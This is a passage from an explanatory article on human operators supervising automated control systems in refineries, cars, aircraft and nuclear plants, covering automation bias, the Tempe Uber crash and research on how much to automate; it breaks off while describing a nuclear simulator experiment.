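# Human operators, automation and AI in safety-critical control systems

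## What a partly automated control system is, and what its operator does

A partly automated control system is a machine or industrial process that an automatic controller runs from moment to moment while a person supervises and can intervene. Refineries, power stations, airliners, metro lines and a growing number of cars work this way. Engineers call the physical thing under control the plant, even when it is an aircraft. The controller is the device or program that reads measurements and sets valves, motors or control surfaces. The operator is the person who supervises: a control-room operator, a pilot, a driver, or someone on shore monitoring a ship. Safety depends partly on how well the controller works and on what the operator can do when it fails.

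### The control loop and the layers around it

In an invented example, a storage tank at a fuel terminal receives petrol from a pipeline, and a smaller, irregular flow leaves for the bays where road tankers load. If the tank runs low, loading stops. If it overfills, petrol runs down the outside and gives off a vapour that a spark can ignite. The operator enters a target level, and a level controller adjusts the flow into the tank to maintain it. A gauge measures the height of the liquid, the controller compares that reading with the target, and a motor opens or closes the inlet valve by an amount that depends on the difference. The gauge then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats.

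That circle is a feedback loop. Its four parts are the measurement, the controller, the actuator (the part that moves, here the motorised valve) and the plant. An autopilot has the same four parts. Feedback is useful because the controller can correct the level without any information about why it changed. For example, when a tanker starts loading and the level falls, the controller opens the valve wider and the level recovers.

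The same property hides faults. If the tank springs a small leak, the controller lets in more petrol, the level stays on target and the display looks normal. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can camouflage a failure like this until the trend is beyond control. Her remedy was to have the automation also check for unusual movements, which here would mean an inlet valve open further than the flow to the loading bays requires. A stuck gauge is worse, because if the reading freezes below the target, the controller holds the valve open and the tank fills to the brim.

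Designers therefore put other layers around the basic loop. Above it is often an optimisation layer, a program that chooses the targets for many loops at once to save energy or increase output. At the terminal this would be the scheduling software that decides which tank takes the next delivery, and how fast. New control methods tend to be added to this existing structure. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that Yokogawa connected learning-based controllers, trained in a simulator, to the existing control system at the plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa left the safety interlocks, the rules that block dangerous actions, intact.

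The system also has alarms. On the tank, a high-level alarm sounds when the liquid passes a mark somewhat above the target. The alarm can read the controller's own gauge or a second one. If it shares the controller's gauge and that gauge freezes, the alarm cannot detect a rising level either.

Alarms are also easy to add, so they multiply. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* reports that the software vendor Emerson counted more than two million alarms a month, or about 46 a minute, during normal operation at the Romanian refinery. A clean-up brought the figure below 50,000 a month. The industry guideline that Emerson cites allows each operator one alarm every ten minutes in steady running, or roughly 4,300 a month, so even the reduced number meets the guideline only if it is divided among about a dozen operators.

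The operator is also a layer. When the alarm sounds, the operator at the terminal checks the gauge against the pipeline's flow meter, then closes the inlet valve from the console or phones the pipeline company to stop pumping. The next layer is the protection system, a simple, separate system that shuts the plant down or makes it safe when the plant crosses a limit. The tank's protection system is a trip, in which a level switch near the top, with its own wiring, automatically closes its own shut-off valve. If the trip shared the gauge or the inlet valve with the controller, it would fail when they did.

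### The operator's work

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, in which the operator sets goals and watches while a controller does the moment-to-moment work. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Before a delivery, the terminal operator works out whether the tank has room and enters the target level. The operator then watches the delivery and, if something looks wrong, has to find out what it is and act on it. Afterwards the operator may ask a technician to overhaul the gauge. In a steady plant, operators spend nearly all their time monitoring, which people do badly when little happens, but the consequences depend on the few minutes of diagnosis and intervention.

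Diagnosis is hard because the operator sees only measurements, not the plant itself. At the Three Mile Island nuclear station in 1979, a pressure-relief valve stuck open while the control-room indicator showed it closed, and no instrument showed how much water covered the reactor core. The operators concluded that the system might flood, so they cut the emergency water, and the core overheated. Ron McLeod, a retired human-factors specialist who worked for ten years in oil and gas, told Knowable Magazine in 2026 that the station would have shut itself down safely if they had done nothing. He also thinks they acted quite logically on the information they had.

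Intervening often means a takeover, in which control passes from the automation to a person. Bainbridge distinguishes two abilities that a takeover requires: the manual skill to steady the process, and the understanding to find the fault so that the operator can recover the plant or shut it down. The operator must first decide whether to take over. McLeod described making that decision repeatedly in a car he acquired in 2022 that can drive itself. A motorway near his home has a limit of 70 miles an hour and a sharp bend where the speed drops to 40. McLeod knows the bend is coming, but not whether the automation has accounted for it. He lacks what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of the plant and of the automation, and what they will do next.

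Some of the operator's work is not automated. Bainbridge noted that in process plants, normal running and shut-down may be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual. In her account, how well automatic or manual control works depends on how predictable the process is. For example, an empty petrol tank returning from maintenance behaves differently from a half-full one. There may be air in the line, the gauge may not register near the floor, and the operator has to fill the tank slowly until petrol covers the inlet, because splashing builds up static charge.

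The sequences are longer offshore. POWER's *No Boots on Deck?* describes pumps, compressors and subsurface drives that have to be restarted in an exact order while wellhead pressures change daily. A single mistake can lose a week of production.

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. This is a single anecdote, but her explanation is plausible. The job is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to acquire or keep the skills that responsibility requires.

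### Stages and levels of automation

"Automated" can mean many things, depending on how much the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the tank, an electronic gauge acquires the information that a worker would otherwise get with a dipstick. Software analyses it to work out how long until the tank is full. A program chooses an action when it recommends slowing the inflow, and the motor on the valve carries it out.

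Within a stage, the machine can have more or less authority. This is usually measured on a ten-level scale that comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. The table applies the scale, as Parasuraman and colleagues later restated it, to a tank whose level is rising faster than planned.

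| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the operator decides and acts unaided |
| 2 | Lists all the options, such as throttling the inlet, switching to another tank or stopping the pipeline |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one, say throttling the inlet |
| 5 | Throttles the inlet if the operator approves |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then throttles the inlet |
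| 7 | Throttles the inlet, then always informs the operator |
| 8 | Throttles the inlet and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | Throttles the inlet and informs the operator only if the program so decides |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the operator |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for safety, because at level 6 the computer goes ahead if the operator doesn't respond, whereas at level 5 it does nothing. A designer probably wants this for closing an inlet valve, but probably not for opening one. Even a simple machine can have a high level of automation. The tank's plain level controller is already at about 8, since it moves the valve all day and the operator finds out only by looking at the screen.

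The 1978 scale was a single line from manual to automatic. Applying it to each stage separately gives a better description of real equipment, which is often high on one stage and low on another. The degree of automation is then how much of the sensing, assessing, deciding and acting the machine does, and with how much authority. At the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, Honeywell and TotalEnergies are piloting software that analyses plant data and warns console operators of trouble an average of 12 minutes before the alarms, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*. The operators still choose and carry out the correction. (The preliminary results cover five forecast events, which is thin, and five good forecasts mean little without a count of the false ones.)

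### Dividing the work, and what is left over

The oldest systematic answer to the question of which tasks to automate is the Fitts list, which the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published in 1951 in a report on air traffic control. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) sets out its eleven entries. According to the list, humans surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying great force precisely, at repetitive tasks, at storing information briefly and then erasing it, at deduction and computation, and at doing many things at once. Read literally, the list implies that a designer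 should give each task to whichever does it better.

The list was hedged because no one could foresee what machines people would later build, and some entries in the human column are now out of date. Perceiving patterns, for example, is now the job of the Port Arthur software. Other critics object that the list is static, or that it overlooks tasks that neither people nor machines do well. The objection that matters most here comes from the safety researchers Dekker and Woods, who deny that people and computers have fixed strengths that a designer can swap one for one, because automating a task changes the work that remains.

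De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of what gets automated, not as a design method. They argue that designers have mostly automated the tasks that machines do better than people, which seems historically right. But a designer who follows the list still has to ask whether the tasks it assigns to people add up to a job that a person can do.

Bainbridge argued that often they don't. Strauch's later tribute to her paper, *Ironies of Automation*, recounts that after Three Mile Island, managers, designers and regulators called for taking operators out of such systems to get rid of human error. Bainbridge saw two ironies in this. The first is that designers also make errors, and those stay in the plant. The second is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection with little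 thought given to supporting them. This leads to her central paradox, that automation leaves the operator a job that only someone already controlling the process could do. At the terminal, an operator who has not worked the inlet valve by hand for months must take it over just when the gauge has failed, with skills that have faded from disuse.

This is an argument about job design, not a measurement, and it applies more strongly to some plants than to others. Where shut-down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge advised shutting down automatically. A storage tank is close to that case, because the trip can close the valve and the result is a delayed delivery. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system has to keep flying it. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. If engineers could not provide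 one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

More than forty years later, these systems still have human operators. McLeod said in the 2026 interview that automation and AI don't necessarily remove the human job but change it from doing the task to supervising the machine that does it. Refinery control rooms went through this change long ago. An anaesthetist who had been trained to monitor patients and give the drugs by hand told him that the work is now sitting and watching the values. Operators are still needed when the control room is far from the plant. POWER reports that Aker BP will run its Yggdrasil oil and gas fields, more than 150 kilometres off the Norwegian coast, from a control room in Stavanger.

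Some vendors now aim for control rooms that run autonomously. In June 2026 Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, which is meant to do this for Borouge International (*Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026). A product launch is weak evidence that a plant can run without operators, and in Honeywell's own pilot at Port Arthur the operators at the console still take the corrective action.

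## Monitoring: why people miss the failures of reliable automation

Operators are bad at noticing when a machine that nearly always works fails, and there is decent evidence that they get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Psychologists describe this problem in three ways. Attention fades during a long, uneventful watch (the vigilance decrement). People stop checking a system that has worked for a long time (complacency). And they rely on a machine's messages, or the absence of them, instead of checking for themselves (automation bias). These overlap, and accident investigators often can't separate them, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

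### Long watches and trusted machines

In a vigilance experiment, a person watches a display for a long time and reports infrequent signals. Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Researchers have since found a similar decline in semi-automated train operation and industrial process control. Given Mackworth's results, Bainbridge considered it humanly impossible to watch for unlikely abnormalities, so an audible alarm had to do it. At the fuel terminal, the high-level alarm does this. But the alarm can also fail, and an operator who has known it to work for years is unlikely to question whether it still does.

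The phrase "humanly impossible" is probably too strong. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For the others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected far fewer of the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. When system monitoring was the only task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

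So the participants could still see a malfunction, but they were busy and had stopped monitoring the part of the job that seemed to look after itself. "Complacency" is a harsh word for this, since a person with three tasks has to neglect something. The experiment also suggests that predictability contributes to missed failures, because the constant group included people whose automated routine was constantly poor. Other research suggests that reliability itself contributes, since people are less likely to detect a failure in systems that fail less often. A tank gauge that sticks once in several years is both very predictable and very reliable, and many operators will never have seen it stick.

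### Following the aid instead of the instruments

In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that automation bias produces. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automation did not alert them to it. In a commission error, they follow an automated instruction without checking it or despite contradictory readings from other instruments. At the terminal, an operator who overlooks a rising level because no alarm has sounded makes an omission error. An operator who opens the inlet valve because the software recommends it, even though a second gauge shows the tank nearly full, makes a commission error.

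Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for both in an experiment published in 1999. *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), in the trade magazine Aviation Today, presented the result as a warning about cockpit design. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments never were.

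| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" is inferred from the other averages. On the unannounced events, students without the aid caught 97% and students with it caught 59%. Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the aided students, which doesn't fit their average of 2.44 misses out of six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

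Even so, the aid helped overall. It increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it was right and reduced them by about 0.52 per event when it was wrong. If the students had behaved the same way at any error rate, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it was wrong on about one event in five. This calculation weights all events equally, but in a plant a few dozen timelier valve adjustments don't make up for one overfilled tank.

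Surprisingly, the students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task tended to make more errors (the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors). *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as something people do, distinct from the trust they feel, and these results support that view. A survey of whether operators trust a system may therefore reveal little about whether they check it.

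Mosier, Skitka and Heers found omission and commission errors among professional pilots of highly automated aircraft too, although pilots have more at stake than students earning course credit. When they explained their decisions, some of the pilots also "remembered" cues that had not been there. Investigators should allow for such false memories when they interview a crew after an incident.

### Faults that the controller hides

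Sometimes the display shows no sign of a failure, even to an attentive operator, as when the level controller compensates for a leak in the tank. Suppose road tankers draw 300 cubic metres of petrol an hour and the inlet valve can admit at most 400. If the tank leaks 10 cubic metres an hour, the controller raises the inflow to 310 and the level stays on target. If the leak grows past 100 cubic metres an hour, the valve cannot open any further and the level begins to fall. By then the tank is losing roughly a road tanker's load every 20 minutes.

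The flow readings are evidence of a leak because 310 cubic metres an hour enter and only 300 leave, yet the level does not rise. The kind of automatic check that Bainbridge recommended can detect this leak, but it can miss smaller ones. If each meter can be wrong by 1%, the two can disagree by about 6 cubic metres an hour when nothing is leaking. An alarm that ignores differences of that size will also ignore a leak of 5 cubic metres an hour, which adds up to 120 cubic metres a day.

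Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Versions of the Fitts list counted "graceful degradation", the ability to keep working slightly less well when something is wrong, as a human advantage over machines. She thought computers should not imitate it, because it makes failures harder to detect. However, a controller that disengages at the first anomaly hands the plant to the operator more often, and some plants are safer under a degraded controller than under an operator who has been taken by surprise.

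### Checking results instead of decisions

Bainbridge also argued that, when a computer makes the decisions, "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". Companies install a computer to make decisions because it is faster than a person, takes more into account and applies more exact criteria. An operator therefore cannot, even in principle, check in real time whether the computer is applying its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, the operator has no better standard to judge those decisions by.

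This argument is much weaker if the operator checks only the results of the decisions. The terminal operator doesn't need to know why the scheduling software chose a particular tank or flow, only that the level is below the alarm mark and rising no faster than planned, which anyone can read from a second gauge. Suppose the petrol's surface covers 1,000 square metres and the inlet valve sticks fully open while nobody is loading, so the level rises 40 centimetres an hour. If the rim is 40 centimetres above the alarm mark, the operator has an hour to act after the alarm.

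The check works here because the bad result appears well before the harm, on an instrument the controller doesn't use, and because someone set the limit in advance. Many systems lack one of these conditions. In a batch process, the correct values change from stage to stage, so, as Bainbridge pointed out, the operator needs special training or displays to know what they should be. On the road, the bad result and the harm come almost together. A driver who waits to be sure the car won't brake will react too late, so the driver has to predict what the automation will do, which again raises the question of how it decides.

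Bainbridge noted that if the acceptable range is clear enough to put on a display, a computer can also do the monitoring, and it isn't subject to boredom. Operators therefore check results most dependably in the cases where a person is least needed. At the tank, the operator is left to notice whatever nobody thought to set a limit for, such as a smell of petrol or a puzzled phone call from a tanker driver.

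If a person must monitor a computer's decisions, Bainbridge advised making the computer decide by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. She also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

### Drivers who look and drivers who look away

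Cars that steer and control their own speed under supervision put ordinary drivers in the position of control-room operators. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments for Volvo with 106 drivers, who supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the experimenters had explained the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

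The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites this result, as "almost 30 per cent", among examples of people who trust machines despite warnings. That is fair, but it leaves out that the drivers were looking, so fading attention can't explain these crashes. Victor and colleagues think the drivers expected the car to deal with the object and did not understand that they needed to act. The result calls for some caution because people on a test track may assume that nobody will let them get hurt, and a driver might reasonably choose to run over a bag.

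A follow-up, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), used data from 54 of the same drivers and reports three patterns of behaviour before the conflict that were associated with crashing. A car might be able to detect such patterns in time, but one emergency from each of 54 drivers is little data for developing an algorithm.

Looking away is the more familiar problem, and there is much more evidence on it, though the results are more mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared manual driving with supervised automation. With the automation on, drivers looked away from the road and other driving-relevant areas more, by 0.51 standard deviations, which is conventionally a medium effect. That finding looks solid, because it did not differ significantly between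 simulators and real roads, and a test found no sign of publication bias (the tendency of journals to favor positive results).

The result for side tasks such as texting is less certain. These rose by 0.28 overall, but the increase was 0.76 in simulators and a statistically insignificant 0.11 on real roads. Only three samples came from simulators, and the test did detect publication bias. People may pick up a phone more readily when they can't really crash. They may also behave better with an experimenter in the car, as there was in most of the studies. Experience with the automation could matter too. In one road study, side tasks did not increase overall, but drivers already used to the automation did more of them when it was on.

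Mental workload hardly differed (0.04), although many people would expect automation to reduce it. Vasta and Biondi suggest that supervising automation bores drivers, who then look around to bring their workload back to a comfortable level. This result neither supports nor refutes that explanation, since drivers who kept themselves occupied would show no difference in workload. More glances away from the road don't necessarily mean more crashes. US guidelines for in-car devices treat single glances of more than two seconds, or glances totalling more than 12 seconds for a task, as dangerous.

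### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. The automation detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. With each change, the software treated her as a new object and dropped her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to then delay hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take over.

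The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Earlier in the trip, she took control within three seconds of an alert that the automation was disengaging, but she received no such alert for the pedestrian.

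The NTSB calls the Uber operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible, but someone who streams a show for a whole trip may have decided beforehand not to watch the road, and we can't tell which from one crash. Uber had also removed or neglected safeguards that might have helped in either case. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from the camera facing the operator in each car. Uber had also set Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever the test system was driving.

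### Advice from AI

Control rooms are now getting software that recommends actions, some of it built on language models, and it is unclear whether older findings on automation bias apply to it. The way researchers measure reliance matters, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three definitions of over-reliance from earlier research. The first is accepting advice more often than it is correct, and the second is accepting wrong advice more often than right advice. The third and strictest also considers what people would have decided alone. By this definition, people rely too much if they abandon a correct answer because of bad advice more often than they correct a wrong answer because of good advice.

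Skitka's students would not be at fault under the two looser standards. About 94% of the aid's instructions were correct, and the students followed about 93% of all its instructions, accepting correct ones more often than wrong ones. Yet they also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, even though the true reading was in front of them. For a safety-critical plant, the rate at which operators follow wrong instructions is the one to measure, and measuring it requires an experimenter to insert wrong advice deliberately.

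Few recent industrial experiments seem to be designed to test what operators do when an aid is wrong. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* compares a chat interface that uses a language model with a conventional dashboard for industrial tasks, and asks participants how willing they would be to rely on each. Their answers may not match what they would do, since the students in Skitka's experiment obeyed their aid even though they doubted it. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) is closer to real operation. Its participants, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant in four groups of 23. One group had an unimproved alarm system, and another had the most support, including an AI system that helped with decisions. Such a comparison can measure the average effect of the support, but not how operators respond when it is wrong.

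*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a medical study, is a better template. In it, 35 physicians and other senior clinicians worked through time-critical cases with simulated AI support. The experimenters made a quarter of the recommendations wrong and told the clinicians that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. A refinery operator is in much the same position, knowing that the automation can fail but not how often.

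Researchers have begun to test AI agents for air traffic control with people in the loop, as in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes software that predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead and recommends how to keep aircraft apart. The software can fail by creating a new conflict between aircraft while resolving another, or because it lacks information that the controller has. According to the framework, controllers no longer have to simulate the flight paths in their heads. That saves effort, but a controller without that mental picture is probably less likely to anticipate the new conflict.

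Language models add another difficulty because their advice can be mostly right but wrong about one valve, whereas a level alarm is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that fluent, confident prose makes such errors hard to detect because readers mistake polish for reliability. This concern is reasonable, but evidence from the public's use of chatbots applies only indirectly to trained operators.

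### What reminders, training and forced checks achieve

Driver monitoring addresses only the behavior it measures. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that alert operators who look away from the road for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. Such a system would probably have detected the Tempe operator's phone use, but it would have missed the Volvo drivers because they were looking at the road.

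Telling people to check automation has a poor record. In a second experiment that Skitka reports, 144 students flew the same kind of simulation alone or in pairs. Some were told they must verify all of the aid's output, and for half of them the word "Verify" appeared with each of its directives. Neither measure reduced errors significantly. Training that explained automation bias cut commission errors from 3.84 out of six with the ordinary instructions to 2.59, but did not reduce omission errors. A plausible explanation is that a suspicious operator can doubt an instruction on the screen, but a missing alarm gives no cue for doubt.

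The second person did not help in that experiment either, whereas the NTSB counts the removal of Uber's second operator as the loss of a safety layer. Both findings can be true, because Skitka's co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work on while they monitored. A colleague in the passenger seat of a test car would have taken over the note-taking and would almost certainly have noticed the operator watching a television show.

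Holding people accountable has also had mixed results. In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that a company policy would have the same effect.

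The way an AI presents its advice can affect whether people follow it when it is wrong. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI adviser. Questions that prompted people to reflect on its suggestion made them more likely to follow correct advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. Displaying the AI's confidence also helped, but people shown its past performance still tended to follow wrong advice. Reflection takes time, so the questions are better suited to scheduling a delivery than to responding to an alarm.

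Plants have long required operators to write down readings at set times to make them check the instruments, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The 1993 experiment, in which changing reliability kept people alert, suggests a more promising kind of forced check. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes that software for submarine crews should handle most security alerts itself but regularly send a sample to a person for review. The paper reports no data yet. Bainbridge thought that deliberately making the computer fail more often would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Sampling ordinary decisions for review avoids that problem, but a reviewer who finds nothing wrong for months may stop paying attention.

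More warnings can make matters worse. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey in which computer-security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not act on 67% of them and reported that 83% were false. People who work under those conditions learn to ignore alerts, which is usually the correct response because most of the alerts are false.

This is a good reason to add protection that works whether or not anyone is watching. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. A simulation of the Tempe crash gives an estimate of how much the first option could have helped. Volvo ran it with its own emergency braking switched on, assuming ideal sensors and no response from the driver, in 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. According to the NTSB, the car missed her in 17 variations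 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

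## How much to automate: routine performance against recovery from failure

If operators stop checking automation that works well, one remedy is to automate less, so that they stay involved enough to take over. The plant would then probably run a little worse on days when nothing fails. Human-factors researchers have argued for decades about whether this trade-off is real and how large it is. Laboratory studies provide decent evidence for it, but there is little evidence from control rooms.

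### The lumberjack effect and the automation conundrum

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. According to this model, a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails, because the operator has lost situation awareness. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a computer aid that helps surgeons navigate during an operation, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. If the model is right, surgeons will work faster and more accurately the more the aid does, but its errors will also cause more harm.

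Endsley's automation conundrum is the general statement of the problem. The more reliable and robust automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*). The lumberjack effect concerns how much the automation does rather than how reliable it is, but in practice the two tend to rise together because designers give more authority to reliable machines.

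Neither claim implies that more automation makes a plant less safe overall. Suppose the fuel terminal is choosing between software that warns of a rising level and software that also sets the inlet valve. In this invented example, operators using the warning software set the valve themselves, and their ordinary slips raise the level to the trip in 50 of every 100,000 deliveries. With the valve-setting software, such slips do so in only 10. Each program fails in 100 of every 100,000 deliveries. Operators miss 5% of these failures when they set the valve themselves and 20% when the software sets it.

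The warning software then leads to 55 trips (50 + 5) and the valve-setting software to 30 (10 + 20), so more automation is better even though recovery is four times worse. If both programs failed ten times as often, the totals would be 100 and 210, and the warning software would be better. The totals are equal when each program fails about once in 375 deliveries.

By the same arithmetic, more reliable automation can reduce trips despite the conundrum. If the vendor made the valve-setting software fail a tenth as often, and operators responded by missing twice the share of its failures, those failures would cause 4 trips instead of 20. A designer therefore needs to know how large the effects are, but most of the research gives only their direction.

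### Eighteen experiments

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees within each experiment, starting with manual work at zero. One version of a system ranked above another if it had more authority at the same stage, took over a later stage, or both. They couldn't have used this method to rank a system with a lot of authority at an early stage against one with a little authority at a later stage, but none of the experiments compared two such systems.

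They then ranked the results in each experiment, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is +1 if every pair is in the same order in both and −1 if every pair is reversed. For example, if performance improves from each of three degrees to the next, tau is 1. If it improves only at the highest degree and the other two tie, tau is 0.82. The table gives the averages across experiments.

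| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the first is strong. The tests were one-tailed, so they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. That is defensible when the prediction was made beforehand, but two-tailed tests would double the p-values, leaving only the benefit in routine performance significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. In five of the nine experiments on recovery, it got worse as automation increased.

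Tau also measures how consistently results go in one direction, not how large the effect is. If each extra degree of automation delays recovery by half a second in one experiment and by a minute in another, both experiments get the same score. An experiment too small to detect a real effect contributes a zero. So we can't use these numbers to estimate the 5% and 20% in the tank example.

### Between analysing and choosing

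The most practically useful finding is that the damage seems to begin when automation helps choose the action. Six of the experiments compared this kind of automation with automation that only gathers and analyses information. Their average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for the return to manual control, so both sides of the trade-off looked much stronger.

The proposed explanation is that people understand and remember a situation better when they have to work out what to do about it. At the terminal, an operator who is given only a prediction of when the tank will be full has to consider the inlet valve, the other tanks and the pipeline, whereas a recommendation to slow the inflow to 200 cubic metres an hour can be followed without thinking about any of them. An operator who has accepted such recommendations for months has to work out the situation from scratch when the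 recommendations stop.

Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation below which the benefits come without drawbacks, so they rejected the older advice that a medium degree is best. Where recovery from failure matters a great deal, they advised keeping operators at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

This advice is sensible, but the evidence behind it is much weaker than the −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured the return to manual control, with taus of −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and Manzey co-authored both. The results may still be right, but two experiments from one group are a small basis for a general design rule.

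### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four experiments used anyone else, and that those four show little sign of the predicted pattern. But only one of the four measured recovery. It tested air traffic controllers and found no effect of the degree of automation. The meta-analysis therefore provides almost no evidence about how professionals recover.

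In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tried to fill this gap with data from a 2002 experiment in a full-scale nuclear simulator at the Halden research project in Norway. Eight licensed crews worked through operating procedures with a computerised procedure system. The system had four settings, starting with manual, and carried out more of the steps itself at the higher settings.

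Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system. The test took about half an hour, and one relief valve stuck open during it. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant followed, and then an automatic reactor shutdown, which activated the relief system again. The crew had to notice the stuck valve and close a second valve in the same line in time to prevent a rapid loss of coolant.

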